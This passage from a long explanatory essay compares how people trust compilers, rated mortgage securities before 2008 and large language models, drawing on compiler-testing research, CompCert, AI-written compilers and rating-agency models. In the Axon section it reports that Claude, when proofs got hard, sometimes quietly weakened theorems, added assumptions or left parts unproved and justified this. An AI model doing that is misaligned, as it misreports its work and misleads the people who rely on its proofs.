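Programmers rely on compilers much as chip designers rely on synthesis tools. They write source code, and the compiler translates it into processor instructions that hardly anyone reads, even when the software runs pacemakers or financial servers. But chip companies routinely use a separate tool to prove that a synthesized circuit matches its description, while most software companies only test the finished program.

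### From source code to machine code

A compiler reads the source text, builds an internal representation of the program, improves it in a series of steps called optimizations, and writes out machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a small example of an optimization. This statement in the language C sets the lowest eight bits of a 32-bit number y to 1 and leaves the other 24 alone:

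```
y = y | 255;
```

A literal translation would fetch all four bytes of y, change the lowest one and store all four again. But the lowest byte will end up as eight ones whatever it was before, so there is no need to fetch anything. A good compiler for a PC produces one instruction:

```
movb $-1, y
```

This stores −1, which in binary is eight ones, in the lowest byte of y. Anyone who knows assembly can read the line, and compiler engineers know the rule that produced it. But a large program contains millions of such lines, and people seldom look at them unless something goes wrong.

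Before each optimization, the compiler must check that the change is safe at that point in the program. LLVM, one of the two most widely used C compilers along with GCC, once made a change like this one even though another instruction had altered the number in the meantime.

### How a compiler can delete a safety check

The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as adding to a signed integer that already has the largest possible value. If a program does one of these things, the standard places no requirements on the result. Compiler writers use this freedom to make programs faster.

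Suppose a ticket office counts its sales in a signed 32-bit integer, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. On most processors, adding 1 to that number gives a large negative number, and a programmer tries to catch this:

```
if (sold + 1 > sold)
    sell_ticket();
else
    report_overflow();
```

In ordinary arithmetic, sold + 1 is always greater than sold. The only exception is an overflow, which C leaves undefined, so the compiler may ignore it. It deletes the test and the error report:

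```
sell_ticket();
```

Yang and colleagues found that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated such a comparison as always true, even though they computed the largest integer plus one as the most negative integer, so the programmer's test would have worked if the compiler had kept it. A correct test compares the count with the maximum before adding to it.

Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted programs, lost a safety check in a similar way. After a routine cleanup, its code shifted the number 1 left by 32 places, which is undefined for a 32-bit integer, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing.

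These compilers followed the standard, so testing them against it would not have revealed a fault. The programmer misunderstood what C means, and the mistake is easy to miss because the source code looks right.

### Finding bugs by disagreement

Compilers also break valid programs. Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years looking for such errors with Csmith, which generates random C programs.

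Csmith starts with one function and repeatedly chooses the next piece of code at random from the grammar of C. It might add a loop, an assignment or a call to a function that does not exist yet, in which case it writes that function too. It checks each new piece for undefined behavior and discards unsafe ones, because a program with undefined behavior can give different results under different compilers even if none of them has a bug. It also wraps arithmetic in guards against overflow. When run, the finished program prints a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables.

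Nobody knows in advance what the checksum should be, so the researchers used differential testing. If two compilers' versions of a program print the same checksum and a third compiler's version prints a different one, the third compiler is probably at fault.

The assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli had doubted, held up well for compilers. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test. They suggest this is because compilers differ so much in how they represent programs internally. Comparing compilers' outputs would still miss an error that every compiler shared.

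The group reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including some that companies routinely used for safety-critical devices. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The most common cause was a faulty check of whether code could be safely simplified. For example, a compiler can shorten "x is 3 or x is less than 12" to "x is less than 12," because 3 is less than 12. LLVM wrongly shortened "x is 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3." It had compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293.

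The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, which appeared when lines the suites already tested ran in new combinations. GCC's suite already ran 75.1 percent of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised this only to 75.6 percent. Anyone who relies on such percentages, as the IRS did when it aimed to test 80 percent of the code in its new tax software, can miss bugs of this kind.

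It is less clear how much these bugs matter to ordinary users, since nobody writes programs like Csmith's. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe a dispute between people who regard every mistranslation as a ticking bomb and others who question whether bugs found this way are worth fixing. Compiler developers evidently thought many were, since they fixed most of those reported in GCC and LLVM and classified 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. At least eight times, application developers independently ran into a mistranslation that the Utah group had also reported.

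### What CompCert's proof covers

One of the 11 compilers, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof. It proves that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program has no undefined behavior, the assembly code behaves as the source code does (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says in its fact sheet *CompCert C Compiler* (2025) that the proof covers every step from the syntax tree, a structured form of the source, to the generated assembly code. Csmith found six mistranslations in the unproved code that builds the tree. In one of them, CompCert treated −1 as greater than 1 because it compared them as unsigned numbers. The main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of this code. By early 2011, Csmith had spent about six years of processor time testing the version then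 in development without finding a mistranslation. It found none in the proved optimizations, though it had found mistranslations in the optimizations of every other compiler it tested.

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed CompCert's later bugs, including some in experimental versions, and again found none in the proved parts. Most were in the unproved code at the end of compilation, which expands the last instructions and prints them as text. One experimental version printed "and" instead of "nand," which gives the opposite result. A faulty routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four families of processors. These were ordinary programming mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic testing to catch them.

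They also found errors in what the proof assumes. CompCert's descriptions of some instructions omitted registers (small storage slots in the processor) that those instructions overwrite. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting values in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that kept values there and proved it correct, and the compiler could still have produced wrong code.

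Code from the proven compiler also runs slower. According to its manual, CompCert produces code for 64-bit ARM processors that reaches about 90 percent of the performance of code from GCC at a low optimization setting. Some customers accept this, including Framatome, a French maker of nuclear equipment, which uses CompCert for systems that shut down reactors. Its engineers draw diagrams, a generator turns these into C, and a separate program that shares no code with the generator checks the C against the diagrams. CompCert compiles the C only after this check. Berard and Kreckel (2026) explain in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* that the company still has to test the complete system.

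### Newer tests, more bugs

Csmith now finds little in the main compilers. In an experiment reported in *RVISmith* (2025), it ran for a week on GCC 14.2.0 and LLVM 19.1.4 and found no bugs. A generator specialized to test how compilers handle certain instructions for processing many numbers at once found several in the same experiment. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, not because no bugs remain. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* reports that their own generator, YARPGen, found 122 more bugs after they rebuilt it to concentrate on loops.

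Language models have made it easier to write varied tests. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) had a model rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects, checked the results, and combined them into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. They found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them mistranslations. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* reports that in 2026 a programmer using AI tools took three days to find 40 programs that ptxas, a compiler for Nvidia's graphics chips, mistranslated. A week later the count was about 80, though some of them probably share a cause.

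Such bugs can undermine other guarantees. A zkVM produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, but it runs the compiled program. If the compiler has mistranslated the source, the proof is valid for the wrong program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) collects 88 bugs, reported between July 2022 and September 2026, that could cause this in programs written in Rust.

Finding bugs early is cheap by comparison. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports a three-year search of the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that handle cryptocurrency. The search found 25 mistranslations, 17 of which had not yet reached production code, for just under $15,000 in computing.

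### Code found by search

The optimizations above follow rules that somebody wrote. A superoptimizer instead searches for the shortest sequence of instructions that does a given job. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) introduced the idea with a program that tried every sequence in order of length. The program found a way to compute the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions without any branches, using the processor's carry bit in a way few programmers would think of. Massalin tested candidates on selected inputs and then studied those that passed by hand.

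In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev searched for faster ways to sort short lists. It treated writing assembly code as a game in which each move adds an instruction and correct, fast code earns a reward. For three numbers it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best routine it was compared with. DeepMind's researchers could explain afterwards that a later instruction was unnecessary because an earlier step had already put two of the numbers in order. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines.

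AlphaDev scored its candidates by running them on test inputs. For routines this small, testing can show whether a routine is correct. The behavior of a routine that only compares and moves numbers can depend only on their order, and three numbers have just 13 possible orders, counting ties. A tester can try them all and trust the routine even if nobody can explain it.

Most larger pieces of code can't be tested on every possible input. DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best. It sped up part of an AI model's code by 32 percent after a compiler had already optimized it. The researchers compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input, which required them to understand the code.

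### A C compiler written by Claude

AI can now write the compiler itself. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the company's model Claude write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

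Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. So he had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and had Claude's compiler handle the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

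The compiler still needed GCC to compile a small piece of code that starts Linux on PCs, because its own version was too big. Its assembler and linker, which turn assembly code into a finished program, were unreliable. The programs it produced ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Toward the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, then tested the compiler with random programs (Regehr, 2026). He started from another tester's finding that it mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. He reduced each failure he found to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it. After 11 repairs, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and as many from Csmith. By the 3/n rule, each result supports a failure rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 for programs of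 that kind. Regehr expects more bugs in the parts of C that the two generators do not cover.

He also could not say whether the repairs were good in any deeper sense. "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler," he wrote. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and, according to Willison, was generally impressed.

The price soon fell. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a C compiler that agents using a cheaper model wrote in about five days for $44.38. It passed 61 of 100 Csmith programs at first and 93 after repairs, and the other seven also ran too long when compiled with an established compiler. But the agents had used those same 100 programs to make the repairs, so this result is much weaker evidence than Regehr's, which came from fresh programs.

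### Letting AI write the proof

Machine-checked proofs offer a way to trust an AI-written compiler without reading it. In 2026 Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, supervised Claude as it wrote Axon, a compiler for a small language, along with proofs in the language Lean. The work took 34 days. Rinard says in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) that he did not examine any of the verified code.

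Claude proved the basic translation correct once and for all, but did not prove the optimizations correct. Each time an optimization changes a program, it must produce a certificate, a short argument that the new version behaves like the old one. A small proved checker examines the certificate and discards the change if the argument fails. A faulty optimization can therefore leave a program slower than it could have been, but can't make it wrong. This method works well for code found by search, because nobody has to understand the search.

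Somebody still has to read the theorem, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a weaker one. When a proof became difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the conclusion, added assumptions, or left a part unproved and explained why this was acceptable. A person who checked only that the proof passed could be misled.

Testing also caught a fault that the proof could easily have missed. Axon used register x18, which Apple's operating system reserves. The formal model described the processor but not the operating system, so nothing in it prohibited this. The software a proof depends on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in Lean's own supporting software, which a programmer found while testing a verified file-compression program.

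Other projects suggest that writing the proofs is becoming routine. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes guiding Claude through a substantial proof about one stage of a compiler without writing any of it herself. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how ten agents built a small language with five proved optimizations in a weekend.

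### Why trusting compilers usually works

Programmers are mostly right to trust compilers despite the long record of bugs, because compilers have advantages that few other complex artifacts share.

One is a fairly precise specification. The C standard has gaps, but it usually settles what a valid program should output, so engineers can check independent compilers against one another. Solidity lacks this advantage because, as Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains, its only formal specification is the compiler itself. The project produced a new specification and invited people to find cases where it differs from the compiler's behavior, but finding a difference cannot show which of the two behaviors users want.

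Compilers are also tested by enormous and varied use, and many people would quickly notice a bug that broke common code. This protects typical programs better than unusual ones. Yang and colleagues warn that programmers who write operating systems, use rare compiler settings or generate code automatically may run into bugs quite often. According to the website of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, which they quote, compilers caused most problems with building the library. A cautious team therefore uses common settings and tests the compiled program, especially after changing compilers.

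Bug reports also reach people who can fix the compiler. The LLVM team often fixed the bugs the Utah group reported within hours, and usually within a week. Those engineers had the three abilities that make up understanding: they could work out what the compiler would do to a short program, explain the error and change the code. Most programmers never need these abilities because a small group has them.

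In mid-2026, AI could not yet fully replace that group. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) tested language models on 423 real problems from LLVM's records and found that their ability to solve them was still limited. Claude's compiler had no such group, but it benefited from the work of GCC's. Carlini used GCC to find faults in Claude's compiler, and Regehr gave Codex both GCC and LLVM as references for the repairs. An AI-written compiler for a new language would have no such references unless somebody built them.

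## Mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis

Investors can't check mortgage securities the way engineers check compilers, by running the same program through two of them and seeing within seconds whether the results agree. Investors may wait years to learn whether borrowers will repay, and they can't rerun the economy to see what a recession would have done. In the early 2000s, most investors relied on three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, which grade debts by how likely they are to be repaid.

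The rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of securities made from risky home loans. After house prices fell, many highly rated securities failed. According to MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), the International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2008 that losses would reach $290 billion on just one type of security, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built mostly from mortgage securities.

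### Making a safe security from risky loans

Suppose a bank has made two loans. Each has a 10 percent chance of repaying nothing and otherwise repays $1. The bank pools the loans and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The senior tranche gets the first dollar that comes in, and the junior tranche gets the second. The junior investor loses everything if either borrower defaults, while the senior investor loses money only if both do.

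If the two borrowers default independently, the senior tranche fails only when both default, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The junior tranche fails if either borrower defaults, which happens 19 percent of the time. The bank has moved most of the risk onto the junior investor without removing any of it. But if both borrowers work at the same factory and default together whenever it closes, both tranches fail 10 percent of the time, and the senior investor has no extra protection.

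Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, describe the cases in between with a default correlation, c. If each loan defaults with probability p, then:

P(both default) = p² + c × p(1 − p)

For the two loans, this gives 1 percent when c is 0, 3.7 percent when c is 0.3, and 10 percent when c is 1.

A CDO does the same with a pool of about a hundred debts. Suppose it contains 100 independent loans and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If each loan has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, the senior tranche loses money less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the chance is really 15 percent, it loses money more than 6 percent of the time. An investor who slightly misjudges the loans' chance of default can therefore badly misjudge the senior tranche's risk.

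Banks put home loans through this process at least twice. They first pooled thousands of mortgages, many of them subprime, or made to people with poor credit. The agencies rated about four-fifths of a typical subprime mortgage security AAA. The middle, or mezzanine, tranches were usually rated about BBB, near the lowest rating cautious investors accept, and were harder to sell. Banks gathered BBB tranches from many mortgage securities into a CDO and divided it into tranches again, and the agencies rated most of the CDO AAA.

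### How errors grow

Repackaging also compounds errors in the estimated default rate. Suppose a bank takes the senior tranches of two two-loan pools and creates a new senior tranche that fails only if both fail. With independent loans and a default rate of 10 percent, the new tranche fails 0.01 percent of the time. If the default rate is really 20 percent, each original senior tranche fails four times as often as expected, and the new one fails 16 times as often.

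Coval and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6 percent of the pool's value, a mezzanine tranche absorbed the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. The senior tranches earned AAA and the mezzanine tranches a low BBB, judged by Fitch's default rates for corporate bonds. The researchers then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool in the same way, and the new mezzanine tranche earned AAA.

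They then changed one assumption at a time. When they doubled the bonds' default rate to 10 percent, the original senior tranches lost 0.01 percent of their expected payoff and the original mezzanine tranches lost 8 percent. The repackaged mezzanine tranche lost half of its expected payoff, and its rating fell from AAA to below the bottom of the scale. Even a default rate of 7.5 percent lowered the rating to the BBB range. Raising the correlation within pools from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the repackaged tranche's expected payoff by a quarter.

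Although the simulation doesn't represent any particular market, it suggests that pooling is fairly robust when done once but not when done twice. If anything, it understated the risk of the repackaged tranches, because it assumed that the pools were unrelated, whereas actual mortgage pools often contained loans from the same places and years.

Coval and colleagues also argue that even a correct rating would have left out important information, because a rating estimates how likely a security is to fail but not in what economic conditions. A large pool averages out individual bad luck, so its senior tranche fails mainly in a severe downturn, when investors are also losing money on their other investments.

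### The Gaussian copula

To rate a CDO, an agency had to estimate how likely many debts were to default together. The agencies used versions of the Gaussian copula, which MacKenzie and Spears's *‘The formula that killed Wall Street’* describes as a family of models for estimating the probabilities of different losses on a pool of loans or bonds.

Imagine that each borrower draws a score from a bell curve, and that a borrower with a 10 percent risk defaults if the score is in the lowest tenth. If the draws are separate, the defaults are independent. To link them, a modeler combines a draw that all the borrowers share with one that belongs to each borrower alone:

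score = √ρ × shared draw + √(1 − ρ) × own draw

The shared draw stands for the state of the economy, and the correlation ρ determines how much it matters. At 0 it has no effect, and at 1 it determines everything. A computer repeats the draws many thousands of times and counts how often the losses reach each tranche. For the two loans above, both default 2.2 percent of the time if ρ is 0.3 and 5.6 percent if ρ is 0.8. (These figures differ from those for c because ρ links the scores, not the defaults themselves.)

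Nobody can observe ρ directly. Banks estimated it for companies from stock prices, but mortgage securities had no stock prices and had rarely defaulted. S&P chose 0.3 for two securities of the same kind, such as two backed by subprime mortgages. Someone familiar with the work told MacKenzie that the data were too limited for a reliable estimate and that consistency with past practice had played a part. S&P already used 0.3 for two companies in the same industry, partly because it gave ratings similar to those from an older, simpler method. Moody's also used a figure close to 0.3. Fitch apparently used 0.55, but MacKenzie thinks its ratings may have been no stricter, because its model worked in yearly steps.

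The choice of 0.3 looked reasonable beside a 2004 estimate that put the average correlation between losses on pools of US mortgages at only 0.06. But that estimate used data from 1995 to 2002, when house prices kept rising even through a mild recession, so many borrowers in trouble could sell their homes instead of defaulting. Assuming a low correlation was also convenient. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that with a correlation of 0.5, CDOs made from BBB tranches would not have been worth building.

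Some analysts knew how narrow those conditions were. Coval and colleagues quote an investment manager's account of a March 2007 call in which his colleague asked Fitch what would happen if house prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. Fitch's staff answered that their models would "break down completely." Investors who saw only the AAA rating could not know that it depended on rising house prices.

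Bankers also had a warning about the copula in 2005, during a little-known episode that people in the market called "the correlation crisis." MacKenzie and Spears discuss the copula's role in that crisis in a companion article.

### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the three-year default rates that S&P assumed in its CDO software in June 2006 with the actual defaults of US subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007. By July 2009, far more of these securities had defaulted than S&P had assumed.

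| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

The AAA tranches of the mortgage securities that went into CDOs had mostly survived, though agencies had downgraded many of them. CDOs built from the BBB tranches failed in large numbers. Most CDO contracts define an "event of default," which typically occurs when the assets no longer cover the top-rated tranches. Investors had declared an event of default in over 40 percent of the mortgage-based CDOs from the first half of 2006 and over 80 percent of those from 2007.

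No track record could have justified assuming a three-year default rate as low as 0.008 percent. By the 3/n rule, supporting that rate would have required about 37,500 AAA securities to go three years without a default. Coval and colleagues report that 37,000 US issues of this general kind had the top rating in mid-2007, so practically the whole market would have had to survive. Even that would have been weak evidence, because the rule requires independent trials and many of these securities depended on the same housing market.

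Ordinary software errors contributed too. In May 2008, Moody's acknowledged that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

### Could a careful investor have checked?

In a 2009 speech, *Rethinking the financial network*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that an investor would need to read over a billion pages to fully understand a CDO made from other CDOs. The true figure on his assumptions is about 3.8 million, because his calculation multiplies two page counts that it should add. Haldane assumed that such a product has a 300-page prospectus and holds tranches of 125 CDOs, each with its own 300-page prospectus. Each of those holds 150 mortgage securities with 200-page prospectuses:

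300 + (125 × 300) + (125 × 150 × 200) = 3,787,800 pages

The corrected figure still supports his point. At two minutes a page, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need 63 years to read that many pages. But an ordinary CDO of mortgage securities comes to 30,300 pages, which a large bank could have paid ten people to read in under three weeks.

Reading the prospectuses would have revealed some bad loans, but probably not the main danger, which was that borrowers in hundreds of pools could default in the same year. Each prospectus describes only one pool, so it does not give the probability of such widespread defaults, which the rating agencies misjudged.

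A dishonest seller could make checking harder still. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) imagine a bank that sorts its loans into classes, for example by region and credit score. The bank knows that some classes are "lemons," whose borrowers will all default, but the buyers don't know which. It distributes the loans among many CDOs, each of which pays in full unless defaults pass a threshold. If the bank distributes them at random, the lemons are spread thinly and do little harm. To cheat, it gives some of the CDOs a few more lemons than chance would, just enough to push defaults past the threshold.

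A buyer who can see what is in every CDO could check for tampering by looking for a group of classes that appears unusually often in some group of CDOs. But 100 classes contain about 5 × 10²⁰ possible groups of 20, far too many to check one by one. Arora and colleagues argue that no practical shortcut exists, even if the buyer's financial model is correct. In some versions of their model, the buyer can't prove the tampering even after losing money.

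Arora and colleagues' argument depends on an unproved conjecture that no efficient method can find certain dense clusters hidden in large random networks. The conjecture is a serious one, since cryptographers have proposed a code based on it. However, the market in the model is much simpler than a real one. The researchers also found that, at least in this simple setting, sellers could make their products tamperproof by designing them differently.

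In the best-known allegation of rigging, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Goldman Sachs in 2010 of letting the hedge fund manager John Paulson help choose the mortgages behind a CDO called Abacus without telling the buyers that he was betting against it. Two European banks lost almost $1 billion on the deal within months. Goldman settled the case for $550 million without admitting or denying the allegations. To detect the alleged rigging, the buyers needed to know who had picked the mortgages, rather than solve a hard mathematical problem.

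### Two groups of experts

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed 77 people who worked in these markets. He argues that the way banks and rating agencies divided the work contributed to the crisis.

Modern mortgage securities began in 1970 with government guarantees against default, so specialists in them worried mainly about prepayment. Borrowers tend to refinance when interest rates fall, and investors then lose the higher rate. CDOs were first built from corporate debt, and their specialists worried about defaults and how correlated they were. Many CDO specialists came from derivatives trading, where mathematical models were central. A mortgage specialist complained to MacKenzie that the mathematicians had "never gone out to collect any money."

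When banks started building CDOs from mortgage securities, the rating agencies split the work between two groups. The mortgage group rated each mortgage security. The CDO group took those ratings as given and treated the securities much like corporate bonds.

Each step followed normal practice, but the combined result included the benefit of diversification twice. One company may fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, so a pool of many companies' debts is much safer than the debt of one. A mortgage security already contains thousands of loans from around the country, so individual borrowers' bad luck has largely averaged out. The remaining danger is that house prices will fall everywhere, and combining a hundred such securities does little to reduce that danger.

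Around 2006, a few CDO specialists at one rating agency briefly bridged this gap between parts by starting from the mortgages themselves instead of the ratings. They found that the correlation between BBB tranches was about 0.8, not 0.3. But they never wrote up the result, because they weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and knew their method was simplistic. MacKenzie learned of it from one of them, and there is no published calculation to check.

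He also compares these CDOs with CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs. For those, the agencies' CDO groups did the whole analysis, down to the underlying companies' debts. This made the products less profitable to build, and their market stayed much smaller. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labor mattered, not just the pursuit of fees. But the two cases also differ in scale. By Haldane's figures, a CDO of mortgage securities could depend on up to 750,000 mortgages, and MacKenzie's interviewees thought that analyzing them all together was still not fully practical. The agencies may have split the work partly because neither group could have done all of it.

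CDOs also displaced investors who had studied the loans. Until the early 2000s, investors in BBB tranches often examined the records of individual mortgages, sometimes for a week, and refused to buy until the bank replaced the ones they disliked. By 2005 or 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of these tranches. CDO managers often had less than a day to examine them and had to buy something to earn their fees. Banks could then sell securities based on loans that the earlier investors would have rejected.

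### Complexity or self-interest

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) seems to offer another explanation. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them.

In 2007, traders could buy insurance on mortgage securities they didn't own, so a single default could cause losses to many parties. That June, Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two failing hedge funds and found it could sell them for only about 20 percent of their face value. This lowered CDO valuations around the world. Haldane similarly argued in a speech that the links between banks absorb small shocks but spread large ones, and that banks had become so alike that the same shock hurt them all.

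Perrow himself rejected this explanation in a 2010 essay, *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident*. He accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this was the main cause of the crisis. A normal accident happens despite people's efforts to prevent it, but he argued that powerful people in finance and government had pursued their own interests and ignored warnings about the risks.

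Plenty of evidence points to bad incentives. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could choose the agencies that offered the best ones. Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from rating such products. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst at one agency who wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." A manager there hoped he and his colleagues would be rich and retired before the "house of cards" fell. Some people also understood the products well enough to profit from their failure. Paulson made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly by betting against them.

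Greed does not fully explain the rating agencies' errors. One study that MacKenzie cites found signs that the agencies relaxed their standards for mortgage securities between 2005 and 2007. But the share rated below AAA fell only modestly, from roughly 24 to 19 percent. Actual default rates were between 12 and over 300 times what S&P had assumed, so relaxed standards probably do not explain most of the error.

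Morgan Stanley's losses are also hard to explain by greed alone. One of its trading groups expected trouble in the mortgage market and bet about $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities. But the same group trusted the supposedly safest CDO tranches enough to take on their risk, and the bank lost $9 billion.

MacKenzie's account explains this kind of mistake better than Perrow's, and incentives explain why people with doubts had little reason to pursue them. Both explanations imply that people could have understood the danger. Apparently none of Fogbank's makers knew that the impurity mattered. In the mortgage market, some traders and at least a few analysts saw the problem in time, but the people who rated and bought the CDOs either didn't learn of it or didn't act on it.

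### The Bank of England's warning about AI financing

Central bankers now have similar worries about the financing of AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described it as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was becoming more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The Bank added that spillovers between markets had been limited so far and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

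Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the biggest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this total includes existing debt and promises that do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets, such as leases, guarantees and commitments to buy equipment, and that it is not an estimate of losses.

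Much of the AI financing depends on AI earning enough to pay for the data centers, just as mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis depended on house prices continuing to rise. Lenders who spread their money among several cloud companies, chip makers and data-center operators may therefore be less diversified than they appear. Outsiders may also find it hard to trace who would bear the losses.

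Cloud companies' bonds are much simpler than CDOs. A bond investor has a claim on a large business with other sources of income and published accounts, whereas a CDO investor has a claim on the middle slice of a pool of middle slices. Rating the bond does not require guessing the correlation among thousands of home loans. The leases and guarantees are harder to judge, because a lender can understand its own contract without knowing how many other contracts depend on the same AI company paying its bills.

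## Large language models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of billions of numbers that no person chose. A determined investor, by contrast, could have traced a mortgage security back to loans and houses that somebody understood. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company's developers don't understand how its models do most of what they do.

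Engineers at a laboratory understand how they made their model. They wrote the training program and can explain and change it. They know how they collected and filtered the text, and the model's learning rule is ordinary calculus. But they can't say why the finished model's numbers produce one answer rather than another. In effect, the laboratory has nearly full coverage of the training process, but the model it produces is an opaque part.

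### How a model learns

A model starts as a network of simple calculations whose settings, called weights, are random numbers. Engineers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how loss is calculated. The program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like." The result is the loss for that token. A probability of 0.20 gives a loss of 1.61, and 0.21 gives 1.56, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

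The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts every weight by a small step:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If raising a weight would make "chocolate" more probable, the slope is negative and the program raises the weight. The program repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs the model with the fact that chocolate is a food or with a method for adding two numbers. The model learns such things because they help it predict text.

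This stage is called pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, reward signals chosen by people rate them, and the program, rather than a person, adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

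Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls modern AI "grown more than designed," according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). Thompson's evolved circuit also came from a blind search. A language model is easier to study than the circuit in one respect, because researchers can read every weight exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like, but Thompson had only 32 working cells to explain.

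Laboratories also improve their training recipes largely by trial and error, much as the students in Lille improved their wheels. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. An experiment like this can show that one collection of text works better than another without showing what the model learned from each passage.

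### Looking inside a model

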